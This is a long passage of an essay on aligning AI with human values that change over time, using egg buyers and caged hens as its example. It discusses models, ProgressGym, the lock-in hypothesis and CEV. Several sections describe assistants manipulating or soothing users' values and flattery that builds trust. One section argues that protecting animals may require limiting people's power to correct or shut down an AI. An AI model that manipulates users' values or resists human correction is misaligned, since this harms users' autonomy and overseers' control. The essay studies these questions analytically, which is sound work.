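The AI could still do something acceptable under both outlooks. Suppose it finds cage-free eggs at the price of caged ones. Buying them scores +5 under C and 0 under N, so the purchase passes, and it helps hens without anybody having to settle what the shopper ought to value. If the cage-free eggs cost more, the indifferent shopper will object to paying. Unanimity therefore leaves more room for kindness when it adds little to the price. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

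### Whether better sums would settle it

A defender of real-time reward could accept the result. If the shopper loses 10 points once and gains 10 points four times, perhaps the assistant leaves her better off. Philosophers dispute two assumptions behind this argument: that designers can add up her scores over time, and that 10 points mean the same to her when she cares as when she doesn't.

The shopper's two selves could also exaggerate their scores to influence the assistant. If the caring self knew how the assistant used the scores, she could strengthen her objection from −10 to −50. Constant soothing would then earn −50 + 40 = −10, and the assistant would stop. If the indifferent self could then raise its approval from +10 to +20, the total would be −50 + 80 = 30 and soothing would resume, and nothing in the model prevents further rounds of exaggeration.

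A compromise would count several selves at once. As Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, explain, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted combination of a person's past, present and expected future values. If C has weight w and N has weight 1 − w, five steps of soothing earn

5 × [−10w + 10(1 − w)] = 50(1 − 2w).

Soothing scores higher whenever w is below one half. The formula lets a designer make finer compromises between the person's selves by choosing a value for w instead of choosing one self, but it doesn't determine what that value should be.

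Separating beliefs from values would help in some cases. If soothing works by convincing the shopper of something false about hens, the designer could score every step as she would if she knew the facts, so the assistant would gain nothing by misleading her. But if soothing makes her stop minding facts she still knows, this correction does not help. Carroll and colleagues add that beliefs, moods and values are very hard to separate in practice.

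### Governing influence instead of avoiding it

Some later researchers think that trying to avoid influence is a mistake. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the dynamic-reward model but object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. The AI pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, within limits on how it may change her. One limit applies to the conflict between layers, added up over time:

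Σ γ^t × (conflict at step t) ≤ ε.

Here γ is a number up to 1 that can make later conflict count for less, and ε is the most conflict the designer will tolerate. Another constraint limits how much the person, looking back with her final preferences, would reject what happened.

The hen example shows a weakness in both limits. Suppose the shopper wants cheap eggs. She then has one unit of conflict at each step when she cares about hens and none when she is indifferent. With γ = 1, doing nothing produces five units over five steps, while constant soothing produces one. If ε is 3, the assistant may soothe her under the first limit but may not leave her alone. Once she has her final outlook, she will also approve of the soothing.

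Kanwal and Tran would presumably prefer a different remedy. They suggest that an AI can reduce conflict by changing a practical goal to serve a deeper commitment. For the shopper, that might mean finding affordable cage-free eggs. They also want to limit how far an AI may shift someone's preferences. That could protect the shopper's concern, but a strict limit would also prevent an AI from helping an indifferent person start to care.

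Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, are more willing to let AI shape people. They propose agents that deliberately influence a person's trust, expectations and comfort to make her more satisfied. For example, a robot might slow down to regain a worried user's trust. They also count waiting as an action that can affect someone, which is another reason to doubt that inaction is neutral. As evidence, they report a small study in which people could tell whether the driver of a remote-controlled robot had been told to drive competently or incompetently. This shows that a robot's behaviour affects what people think of the robot, but not that it can change their values.

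Tsoi and colleagues admit that an agent able to influence someone for the better can use the same means to make her worse, and they argue that modelling the influence will help designers build safeguards. But their agent is rewarded for the shopper's satisfaction, so if she is more satisfied when indifferent than when worried, it gets more reward for soothing her worry away. A designer who wants to forbid this needs a way to tell help from manipulation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which proposes describing people's values more richly than preferences alone can, lists this as an open question. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful, because people help friends whose values change without a theory of how to do it.

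### Where the hens are

Every score in the example reflects the shopper's own values. The −10 is there because she minds being soothed, and no score measures what happens to the hens. A fuller model could include the hens' living conditions in the state of the world. C would then give lower scores to states in which hens suffer, but N would score all these states alike, so the hens' conditions would not affect what the assistant does whenever N is the judge. Even when C is the judge, those conditions would count only as much as the shopper minds them, which might be one cent per dozen eggs from caged hens.

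None of the eight rules protects hens for their own sake. ParetoUD guarantees that no version of the shopper does worse than she would without the assistant, but this guarantee doesn't cover hens. If none of the shopper's possible outlooks gave any weight to hens, the assistant could treat them in any way that suited her.

A designer could avoid this by privileging an outlook that gives weight to hens' interests, whether or not the shopper could ever hold it. Carroll and colleagues class CEV as a privileged reward too, though it appeals to what people would want under better conditions. They also note that designers can add outlooks the person could never reach to the unanimity test. A designer could likewise add a reward function for the hens' interests, so that any policy that made hens worse off than they would be without the assistant would fail. But the assistant would not have to improve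 hens' lives, because doing nothing always passes the test, and without the assistant nearly all US farmed animals would still be on factory farms.

One shopper has little effect on how farmers keep hens, which depends on millions of people who influence each other's values and may all talk to similar assistants. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the reward functions in their model could represent the changing preferences of a whole community, and Tomašev and colleagues have begun to model populations in which everyone has an AI assistant.

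## Modelling AI and values across a society

An assistant that slows one shopper's change of mind makes little difference to hens, but if every household had one, assistants could affect how fast a whole society's values change. In July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a model of how quickly people's values change when everyone has an assistant that remembers what they used to value.

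### People, assistants and a moving environment

Three things change in the model:

- V, the values a person holds now.
- M, her assistant's picture of those values.
- E, the social environment, meaning the values that would serve her best in society as it now is. It moves as, for example, a population ages or a farming economy industrialises.

The simulations represent each of 1,000 people as a point in a 60-dimensional space of values, but a single line is enough to follow the argument. On this line, 0 means giving hens no weight and 1 means giving them full weight.

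At each step the assistant updates its picture:

new M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V.

If λ is 0.1, the picture moves a tenth of the way towards what she values now. Her own values change too:

change in V = w(E − V) + α(M − V) + s(N − V) + a small random step.

The first term is what she learns from experience, at a rate w. The second is the assistant's pull on her, with strength α. The third is the influence of the people she knows, where N is the average of their values. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they admit this is not the standard usage, because α measures influence. Since M is an average of her past values, the assistant always pulls her back towards them.

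There is good evidence that AI can influence people, but less that it holds them to their existing beliefs, as the assistants in the model do. In an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, which Tomašev and colleagues cite, short conversations with an AI that argued against people's existing belief in conspiracy theories reduced that belief by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

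### How far behind a person falls

Suppose E moves in one direction at a steady speed v, and leave out the neighbours and the random steps. Eventually the person and her assistant move at speed v as well, but some distance behind. The assistant's picture keeps pace only if λ(V − M) = v, so it trails her by v/λ. It therefore pulls her back with a force of αv/λ. Her learning has to overcome that pull and still move her forward at speed v:

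w × lag = v + αv/λ,

which gives

lag = (α + λ) / (λw) × v.

In the default settings α and λ are 0.1, w is 0.05 and E moves 0.002 per step.

| Case | Lag | Steps behind E |
|---|---|---|
| No pull from the assistant (α = 0) | 0.04 | 20 |
| Default settings | 0.08 | 40 |
| Assistant updates slowly (λ = 0.01) | 0.44 | 220 |

A step has no fixed length, but if each step were a month, the person would be 20 months behind without the assistant's pull, 40 months behind with it, and more than 18 years behind if the assistant updated slowly.

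The default lag does little harm. The model scores a person's values by their fit to the environment, as e^(−2 × distance²), so a perfect fit scores 1. A lag of 0.04 scores 0.997 and a lag of 0.08 scores 0.987, a loss of about 1%. A lag of 0.44 scores 0.68. The serious losses therefore come from assistants that have a strong influence and an out-of-date picture.

People might be slow to notice such an assistant. In the model, how often they use it depends on how well it matches them, not on how well it suits the world around them. With λ at 0.01, the assistant trails its user by only 0.2, and she uses it 82% of the time. If flattery hid nine-tenths of the mismatch from her, she would use it 98% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The lag grows if the assistant also controls what she hears about the world. If half of what she learned from experience reached her through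 its picture of her, the default lag would rise from 0.08 to 0.18.

They also prove that, under steady drift, any fixed pull adds to the combined error of the person and her assistant, and a stronger pull adds more. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because the modelled assistant can only hold her values back. A real one might also teach her something, such as how farmers keep hens. If that doubled her learning rate to 0.1, her lag under the default pull would be 0.04, the same as with neither the pull nor the teaching.

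The formula also holds only when E follows a steady trend. In the simulations, E takes each small step in a random direction, and many of the steps cancel out. If we again leave out neighbours and random exploration, the same equations give a typical distance from E of about 0.006 without the assistant's pull and 0.009 with it. Assistants that remember the past would therefore matter little in a society whose values only move in small random steps, but they would matter if values followed a long trend or jumped.

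### After a sudden change

Wars, inventions and ecological crises can quickly change what a society rewards. To simulate such a shock, Tomašev and colleagues moved E by 0.8 in a random direction and counted the steps until people's average score returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the assistants had a stronger pull, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

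A smaller simulation shifted E by 1.5 at step 30 and ended at step 150. People whose assistants had a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly. Those whose assistants had a strong pull (α = 0.5) stayed far from E but kept using them heavily, because the assistants still matched them.

Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, but it is much weaker than the lock-in people fear from AGI. They prove that the effects of any temporary shock eventually fade in their basic model if all the pulls are positive. If the smaller simulation used the default learning rates, the equations imply that the strongly influenced group still had about 37% of the distance left to cover when the run ended, compared with 6% for the other group. In a longer run, the first group would have caught up too.

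### Institutions, neighbours and two kinds of egg buyer

So far E has moved regardless of what people think. But voters and customers also shape the laws and businesses around them, so Tomašev and colleagues add a version in which E is partly drawn towards the population's average values. If v is the speed at which outside forces alone would move E, and κ is how strongly institutions respond to people, the environment's speed becomes

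v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)).

If κ equals w, institutions move at half the outside speed when the assistants have no pull, at a third with the default pull, and at a twelfth when λ is 0.01. Each person's lag slows the institutions, which then give people less to adapt to. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. A ban on cages might come much later in such a society, though a repeal would also come later.

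Neighbours affect how much people's values differ. In a simple model, two groups live in circumstances that favour opposite values, +1 and −1. If each group learns only from its own circumstances, they end up at +1 and −1. If each learns equally from its own circumstances and from the other group, they settle at +⅓ and −⅓, so neither holds the value that suits its circumstances.

This kind of averaging could be good or bad for hens, because it can end voluntary purchases of cage-free eggs but make a ban on caged eggs easy to pass. Suppose one shopper in ten would pay up to $2 to switch a dozen eggs from caged to cage-free, whoever buys them, and the rest would pay nothing, so the average is 20 cents. If everyone moves halfway to the average, the first group will pay up to $1.10 and the others up to 10 cents. Total concern is unchanged, but nobody will now pay the extra $1.37 for cage-free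 eggs. Everyone will vote for a ban, though, because it also switches the eggs of other buyers. With 1,000 of them, a shopper gains from a ban if each switched dozen is worth only about 0.14 cents to them.

### Assistants that know when to let go

Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment, in which the assistant loosens its hold when a person's values no longer fit her surroundings:

change in α = κ′(α₀ − α) − ηα × (distance from V to E)².

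The second term weakens the pull when she is far from E. As she catches up, the first term returns α to its normal level, α₀. The constants κ′ and η set how fast each term acts. In a simulated shock with α at 0.8, a fixed pull kept the person near her old values, while an adaptive pull let her move away from them.

Weakening the pull isn't enough if the assistant still updates its picture slowly, because M stays near her old values and pulls her back when α recovers. Tomašev and colleagues therefore also raise λ during the shock. They warn that rapid adjustments could make a real system swing back and forth.

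The harder problem is that the assistant has to know how far the person is from E, and nobody can measure E directly. Tomašev and colleagues say that a real assistant would need proxy signals. Plausible ones include complaints, quarrels with friends and signs of unhappiness. An assistant might learn from these that a shopper's views about hens have become unpopular, but not that they are mistaken.

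### When falling behind protects hens

The argument for adaptive alignment treats lag as a disadvantage because the model scores values by their fit to E, not by whether they are right. Someone in Japan after 1868 who quickly learned to enjoy beef may well have scored higher than a neighbour who kept the old taboo. Hens can't reward anyone for considering them, so concern for hens improves a person's score only to the extent that her circumstances, including other people, favour it.

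Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that E is ethically right. They acknowledge that a society can change for the worse, for instance by eroding human rights protections, and that holding people to their past values might then protect against the change. They don't discuss animals, but their equations work the same way whichever direction E moves, so it is fair to infer that assistants which slow the growth of concern for hens would also slow its loss.

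Suppose a person starts with full concern for hens, at 1, and a long recession then holds E at 0 for 50 steps. Her concern falls to 0.08 if the assistant has no pull, to 0.29 with the default pull, and to 0.59 with a slowly updating assistant. The pull therefore leaves her with much more concern to recover from when the recession ends. If she instead starts at 0 and a campaign raises E to 1 for 50 steps, her concern reaches 0.92 without the pull, 0.71 with the default pull and only 0.41 with the slow assistant, because the lag that protected her concern during the recession also delays the campaign's effect.

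Adaptive alignment weakens the assistant's pull as soon as a person's values stop fitting her surroundings, so it would remove the protection just when hens needed it. An ordinary lag would protect hens only temporarily, because if E stayed at 0, her concern would eventually reach 0 in all three cases.

Fixed principles could have a lasting effect. In one extension of the model, developers also pull every assistant's picture towards a set of values C that never changes. If that pull is as strong as the assistant's learning rate, and the other settings keep their defaults, C pulls the person's values as strongly as E does. With C at 1 and E permanently at 0, her concern settles at 0.5. If developers had instead written indifference into C, people would stay halfway to indifference even in a society that had come to favour concern.

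The model also leaves out births and deaths, so Tomašev and colleagues consider it reasonable only for periods within a generation. Over longer periods, lag may not preserve concern, because an assistant can remind a woman of what she used to think about hens, but her granddaughter may never have thought about them.

### Learning the direction of change from old books

An assistant that could predict how values will change would not have to lag behind them. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to build tools for this from 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022, including books, legal documents and letters, nearly all in English. They trained 18 language models on it, with a small one and a large one to represent the people of each century from the 13th to the 21st.

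To compare values across centuries, Qiu and colleagues put about 5,000 questions to the models and summarised the answers as 19 numbers, covering matters such as honesty, loyalty and views about the nature of the world. Two models count as close if their lists of numbers point in similar directions. An AI then moves through the nine centuries and faces one of three tasks:

- **Follow:** match the values of each century as it arrives.
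- **Predict:** match the values of later centuries, having seen only the present and earlier ones.
- **Coevolve:** influence the simulated people as well as learn from them, without holding back the changes that history records.

In the third task, the researchers train the simulated people partly on the next century's answers and partly on the AI's. An AI that keeps repeating old values can therefore slow the change in these people's values.

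Qiu and colleagues tried three simple methods. The first retrains the AI on the current century's preferences. The second fits a straight line to the preferences of the last two centuries and trains the AI on those the line predicts for the next one. Suppose a preference for an answer that mentions hens scores +1, and a preference for one that ignores them scores −1. If the 19th-century model scored −1 and the 20th-century model scored +1, the line predicts +3 for the 21st century, so the method trains on three copies of the preference for mentioning hens.

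The third method fits a curve to the last three centuries and looks two centuries ahead. By the published formula, its prediction is

6 × (this century) − 8 × (last century) + 3 × (the century before).

If people ignored hens in the first of the three centuries and mentioned them in the next two, the prediction is 6 − 8 − 3 = −5, a strong return to ignoring them. A curve through three points can predict that a change will reverse even after it has lasted for two centuries.

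The table gives the scores when Qiu and colleagues trained the AI with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from people's preferences without a separate reward model.

| Method | Follow (out of 8) | Predict (out of 45) | Coevolve (out of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the current century | 7.0 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Straight line, one century ahead | 6.9 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Curve, two centuries ahead | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

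The method that made no forecast did best at prediction, though not by much. The curve did best on the third task, but copying the current century scored 38.6 there with RLHF instead of DPO. With RLHF, the curve also did best on the first two tasks, but it scored lower there (6.8 and 29.5) than copying the current century did with DPO. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and the scores are too close and too dependent on the training method to show that extrapolation works.

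The simulated people may not closely resemble people of their time, either. When asked how God and the king are related, the 13th-century model replied that in many monarchies people often consider the king to be appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval person. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. The models of different centuries gave similar answers about basic morality, which could mean that basic morality is stable or that modern training data influenced the answers.

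### Whether a trend is progress

Even a perfect forecast of people's values would not show that those values were better. Qiu and colleagues say that they assume nothing about the direction of moral progress. But their Predict and Coevolve tasks, which measure how well an AI anticipates value drift, count that drift as moral progress. They give more credit for matching the values of later centuries than those of earlier ones. If there were only three centuries, an AI that matched the first and had nothing in common with the others would score 1, while one that matched only the last would score 3.

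This looks harmless when the change is the abolition of slavery, but not when it is the return of judicial torture to northern Europe. An AI trained just before torture returned would have earned credit for predicting it and, in the third task, for helping people accept it. It is also unclear what trend in concern for outsiders an AI should extrapolate, since studies of two centuries of books have found conflicting evidence on whether the language of such concern has become more common.

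A defender could say that later values need only be better on average. Someone who accepts this for humans might still doubt it for animals, since people now kill many more of them than they used to. Such tools also have a more modest use, which doesn't require anyone to approve of the trend. If an AI could predict that concern for hens was about to fade, people who valued it could act early, perhaps by passing a law while they still had the votes.

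Qiu and colleagues acknowledge another limit of extrapolation. It can strengthen or weaken moral ideas already in the record, but it can't easily produce new ones, and new concepts seem to have driven much of past moral change. Extrapolating from medieval texts, for example, would not lead to the concept of speciesism. They suggest that AI systems might help by doing moral philosophy, weighing reasons instead of continuing trends.

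### One AI that learns from everyone

The DeepMind model gives each person her own assistant, which ties her to her own past. Most current systems learn from all their users together, so they may instead tie each person to other users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same lead author as *ProgressGym*, argues that this could fix false beliefs in place.

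In the mathematical model, many people try to estimate the same unknown quantity, such as how much pain a caged hen feels. Each person collects her own imperfect evidence, tells the AI what she believes, and gets back a summary of what everyone believes. She treats the summary as an independent opinion, although it partly repeats her own, so she becomes more confident. The AI then learns from her increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

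Let n be the number of people, a the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and b the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. Each trip round the loop multiplies the confidence that is being recycled by n × a × b. If this is 0.9, one piece of evidence eventually counts as

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 pieces.

When feedback is weak enough, people become overconfident, but new evidence still leads them to the truth. At a feedback strength of 1.1, echoes of earlier beliefs grow without limit, and early mistakes outweigh everything learned later. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone then fails to reach the truth. In 15 simulated runs at this strength, every group became confident of a wrong answer.

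With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold, but this result depends on how much weight the AI gives the group as a whole. If it gave all 100 people together no more weight than one person, a would be 0.01, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also assumes that nobody notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking, and abilities that AI acquires without learning from people, could work against lock-in.

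The proof concerns beliefs about facts. It applies fairly directly to whether hens feel pain, and a society that settled on the wrong answer could go on mistreating them without any change in its values. It applies less clearly to how much a hen's pain should matter, because that question may have no true answer for people to learn from evidence.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small language model played 100 people with opinions on a contested subject, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an authority that summarised their opinions and reported back to them. On all four subjects tested, the group's opinions converged near one end of the range. However, the instructions specified how far the simulated people should trust the authority, and copies of one language model may agree with each other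 more readily than people would.

### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's GPT models. They analysed 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and picked out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Then they measured how varied these concepts were in what users wrote, from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated).

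If talking to AI makes people more alike, variety should fall over time. It fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues also expected the trend to turn downwards whenever the site switched to a newer version, because OpenAI would have trained that version on more recent human data. On their main measure, this happened at all three switches they could study.

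The second finding is more suggestive, since most other influences on users would not change abruptly on the same dates. But it weakened when the researchers followed individuals. Among the most active 1% of users, variety fell after new versions on all six measures, though the fall was statistically significant on only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07). The falls may also have other causes. A better model might attract people with more specialised work, or regular users might find a few tasks it did well and keep returning to them.

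Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments. AI companies could run these on their own users, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some people but not others. These experiments could show whether AI makes people's opinions more alike and whether the change lasts after they stop using it.

Such a study would also have to measure opinions directly, because what people type to a chatbot is a poor record of what they value. Someone who uses a chatbot only for recipes may care about hens as much as ever. Even a real loss of variety would not show whether concern was growing or shrinking, since users would become more alike whether they all came to care about hens or all stopped mentioning them.

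## What to align AI to if concern may fade

People may come to care more about hens or stop thinking about them, and the designers of a powerful AI have to decide how far it should follow either change. They could have it follow people's values as they change, work out what people would want if they thought better, or give weight to sentient beings regardless of what people come to think. Campaigners who distrust all three plans could try to widen human concern before anyone builds such an AI.

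### Following people wherever they go

Adaptive alignment tries to build AI that keeps up with people's values, which leaves decisions to the people who have to live with them. No company or generation can lock in its own morality, and if the designers have misunderstood what people want, people can correct them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks animals might do fairly well under this approach. According to Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, he argues that human preferences already include the well-being of animals, and that an AI would act on those preferences with more foresight than humans do. Russell also thinks it would be hard to justify building an AI that cared about animals more than people do.

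The egg market supports Russell up to a point. Imagine 1,001 shoppers who each buy one dozen eggs and mind each caged dozen at one cent, whoever buys it. An AI that adds up what they would all pay to get rid of cages finds that it is worth

1,001 people × 1,001 dozens × $0.01 ≈ $10,020,

while switching every dozen to cage-free costs only 1,001 × $1.37 ≈ $1,371. It will therefore end the cages, though no shopper would have paid to switch alone. It would still do so if everyone's concern fell by half. But if concern fell by 90%, the total would be about $1,002, and the AI would bring the cages back.

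This sum leaves out the hens' own interests. Moret objects that this is undemocratic, because on one widely held principle everyone affected by a decision has a claim to have their interests represented. If a hen lays 300 eggs a year, she takes about 14.6 days to lay a dozen. If the AI counts each day in a cage as a ten-cent harm to her, the harm comes to $1.46 per dozen, which is more than the $1.37 it costs to prevent, even if no human cares.

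A defender of this plan can reply that hens will never vote, so some human has to speak for them, as adults speak for children. But we expect a guardian to serve the child's interests, while this plan lets the shopper give the hens' interests any weight, including none.

The argument for human control is stronger than the argument for letting human opinion decide what hens are worth. If an AI gave hens direct weight, people could still keep the power to correct it or shut it down, which would protect against many of the designers' mistakes. But people could also use that power to make the AI stop giving hens weight. If concern for hens disappears, hens will be safe only if something limits what people can make the AI do, so lasting protection requires people to give up some control.

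### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that AI should follow neither what people happen to want nor what its programmers think they ought to want. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), it would do what humanity would choose if people had more knowledge, could think faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, presents it as a plan for an extremely advanced AI whose developers are extremely confident that they can align it to complicated goals. In outline, the AI would do the following:

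1. It builds a detailed model of the mind of every human now alive.
2. It improves the models, leaving the actual people as they are. Each modelled person knows everything the AI knows, can consider all the arguments at the AI's speed, understands herself perfectly and has better self-control.
3. It compares what the modelled people want and looks for wishes that agree.
4. It acts on those wishes. Where people would still end up in different places, it keeps their options open, according to a remark by Yudkowsky in LessWrong's *coherent extrapolated volition*.
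5. The modelled people can change the procedure itself. On a mailing list, Yudkowsky wrote that extrapolated humankind might even choose to write something other than a friendly AI.

If nearly all the modelled people would want to end cages once they knew what hens feel, the AI would end them, even if most actual people were still buying caged eggs. If some modelled people wanted to end cages and the rest didn't mind, the AI could presumably still act, because their wishes wouldn't conflict. But if a large group insisted on keeping wilderness as it is, and another wanted to feed and treat the animals there, the AI would leave the question open. That may be fair to both groups of humans, but it favours the status quo for the animals, and wild animals would go on starving in the meantime.

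CEV works well against some of the ways concern can end. If the shopper's grandchildren forget about hens because they are busy, or because the egg industry has misled them, their modelled selves will know the facts and have time to think. CEV works less well if the value itself changes, because it starts with the people who are alive when it runs. If their loyalties are narrow enough, they may stay narrow however much the people learn. As with any appeal to reflection, nobody knows how far their conclusions would converge.

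Nobody knows how to build it either. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes the view that writing such a program with ordinary skills would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". It adds that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost immediately, partly because his essay had conflated a way of starting an AI with a description of a good place to live.

### Whose volition to extrapolate

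Someone has to decide whose minds to model before any extrapolation can begin, even a perfect one. Yudkowsky chose humans. Moret proposes Sentientist CEV, under which the AI would do what all sentient beings, including those who come into existence later, would agree that they want.

Moret begins with two proposals that almost everyone would reject. One AI would extrapolate only the wishes of the chief executive whose company built it, and another only the wishes of men. After enough reflection, the chief executive might care about everybody and men might give women's interests full weight, but nobody left out would want to depend on that. Moret argues that animals are in the same position under ordinary CEV, since their interests count only as far as reflective humans happen to care about them.

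Animals may even be in a worse position under an AI aligned to humans than other people would be under one aligned to a chief executive. A chief executive is likely to feel more for other people than humans in general feel for animals, and humans have a poor record of treating animals well. If men had kept most women in cages for minor benefits, people would have much more reason to fear an AI built on men's wishes. Moret thinks factory farming should affect our expectations in the same way.

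Moret is most worried about suffering on an astronomical scale. Humans who liked wild nature might spread it to other planets, and an AI might run vast numbers of sentient programs as experiments or as parts of its own software. Animals and digital minds could be made to suffer in such numbers more easily than humans could, because digital minds are easy to copy, wild populations sustain themselves without help, and neither group can easily tell anyone that it is suffering. Moret thinks even a small chance that human-only CEV would lead to such a disaster would be a very strong reason to prefer his version.

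The usual reply is that animals don't need their own place in the procedure, because humans who knew more and thought longer would include them if they ought to. Yudkowsky himself suggested this in 2016. It may be true, but it depends on the concern whose survival is in doubt. The reply therefore can't reassure people who aren't sure that reflective humans will care about hens, and they are the only ones who need Sentientist CEV.

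Yudkowsky also argued that programmers shouldn't be "jerks", and that including animals would mean siding with the people who want them included against the many who don't. Yet he thought it would be wrong to leave out children, people with severe disabilities and people who have never heard of AI, none of whom have any power over the decision. Moret answers that if it is unfair to exclude these people for being powerless, it is unfair to exclude animals too. If designers had chosen a few centuries ago based on what seemed socially acceptable, they would have left out many humans. He adds that if excluding animals matters so much to those who support it, that must be because the exclusion would change what the AI does.

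These replies work only for someone who accepts that animals matter morally, which Moret assumes. Someone who thinks morality is an agreement among humans can condemn the chief executive's AI and see nothing wrong with human-only CEV. The analogy shows that it is a mistake to exclude a group just because those included might care about it anyway, but it doesn't show whether animals are among those who should be included.

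### What a hen would want if she knew more

Extrapolating a human's wishes means imagining what that person would want after reading more and thinking for longer, which people do to some extent anyway. A hen that understood farming, statistics and death would be very different from any real hen. The AI would have to give her language, long-term plans and a view of other beings' interests, and her wishes would depend heavily on how it did so. If it gave her a human kind of reasoning, it might in effect be consulting a human.

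Moret admits that we have no idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want. But he argues that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, so in both cases the AI has to add abilities that the original human or squirrel lacks. He also thinks part of the answer is safe to predict, because every sentient being wants to have good experiences and be free of bad ones.

That part is probably enough for hens in cages, and it hardly needs extrapolation. Browning and Veit's *Longtermism and Animals* describes breeding sows that have a strong drive to build nests but live in stalls with no room to turn round and nothing to build with. This is bad for the sows, and we can see that without working out what they would want if they could reason about their lives. An AI could give weight to the interests animals already have and ignore their hypothetical opinions. It would then no longer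 treat animals as fellow decision-makers, but it would probably do them nearly as much good.

Including everyone also means that very numerous animals could outweigh humans. Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, which may cover insects. There are about 8 billion humans and, on figures that Anthis and Paez cite, over a quintillion insects and other tiny wild animals, or about 125 million for each person. If each of these animals counted for a ten-millionth as much as a human, together they would outweigh humanity by 12.5 to 1. Some people will think this result is right, while others will conclude that the procedure has gone wrong. The outcome depends on how much weight each animal gets, and nobody knows how to set that weight.

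Moret is less worried about predators. Some animals want to kill others, but their prey want even more strongly not to suffer, and under Sentientist CEV the prey's wishes count too.

Moret has the AI consult only the beings who exist when it acts. If it tried to satisfy all the beings who would exist afterwards, it could create a trillion digital minds with trivial wishes, satisfy those, and ignore everyone else. Under Moret's rule, existing beings decide which new minds to create, and each new mind gets a say once it exists. This closes the loophole, but it also means that a suffering population is protected only after someone has created it, so the AI would have to remedy suffering that a more cautious rule would have prevented.

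Moret doesn't conclude that anyone should try to build Sentientist CEV. An AI that values digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then misjudge what they feel, or a programming error might make it pursue the opposite of its goal. An AI that ignored such minds would be less likely to fail in these ways. Suppose human-only CEV has a 20% chance of neglecting animals, a loss of 100, while Sentientist CEV avoids this but adds a 1% chance of an accident with a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 20 for human-only CEV and 10 for Sentientist CEV, so including animals is better. If the chance of an accident is 3%, the expected loss for Sentientist CEV rises to 30, and human-only CEV is better. Moret also fears that a fight over Sentientist CEV could provoke a backlash that left animals worse off than if nobody had tried.

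### Writing concern into AI now

Even without solving CEV, developers can give animals some protection by telling their models to consider them. According to CompassionBench, Anthropic's constitution already contains an explicit instruction about harm to non-human animals. But it isn't obvious what such an instruction should say.

Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, an essay from an animal advocacy organisation, arranges the possibilities from broad to specific. The broadest asks for compassion and fairness. A narrower one asks the AI to reduce suffering and increase happiness in all sentient minds. The most specific tell it what to do, such as replacing all animal farming with meat grown from cells. The essay gives rough degrees of confidence in several candidates:

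- treat sentient beings with compassion: 99.9%
- treat animals as sentient, using the best evidence about how much they can feel: 98%
- work to reduce suffering and increase happiness: 85%
- work to abolish the slaughter of sentient animals for food, clothing and research: 70%

An AI that had to follow all four would do the right thing only if all four were right. The chance of that is at most 70%, and about 58% if the judgements are independent. Each extra instruction protects animals more firmly if it is correct, but also makes a lasting mistake more likely.

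Instructions can also be too broad. Anima International points out that many highly intelligent people believe deeply in fairness and compassion but give animals almost no weight. An AI that learned only those two words could do the same, so the essay proposes at least telling it that both apply to animals.

Even with a clear instruction, the AI has to work out how much a hen's suffering counts. One estimate in the essay is that a human's capacity for good and bad experiences, adjusted for doubts about sentience, is between 1 and about 100,000 times a chicken's. Some decisions don't need a more precise figure. If the AI would count a day in a cramped cage as a $1,000 harm to a human, it would count the same day as a harm of between one cent and $1,000 to a hen. Cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more a dozen, or about 9.4 cents for each day of a hen's life, so they are worth the money unless the human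 capacity is more than about 10,600 times the hen's. On a logarithmic scale, most of the estimated range is below that threshold and so favours getting rid of the cages.

The training method causes more trouble. In one piece, Anima International doubts that developers can teach a model both a principle and how much it should weigh against others, and describes what they can convey as closer to a yes or no. A team led by the piece's author found that most current models call animal welfare important when asked. The models differed most in whether they would stand by this when it conflicted with something else or the user pushed back.

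One remedy would be to train the model on many practical cases and let it infer the rule, as philosophers sometimes do. A company's AI purchasing agent, for example, would learn to choose higher-welfare eggs even if they cost a reasonable amount more. This might work for buying eggs, but nobody knows whether a model trained on shopping decisions would reach a sensible view about altering the genes of wild predators, the kind of question a far more powerful AI might have to answer.

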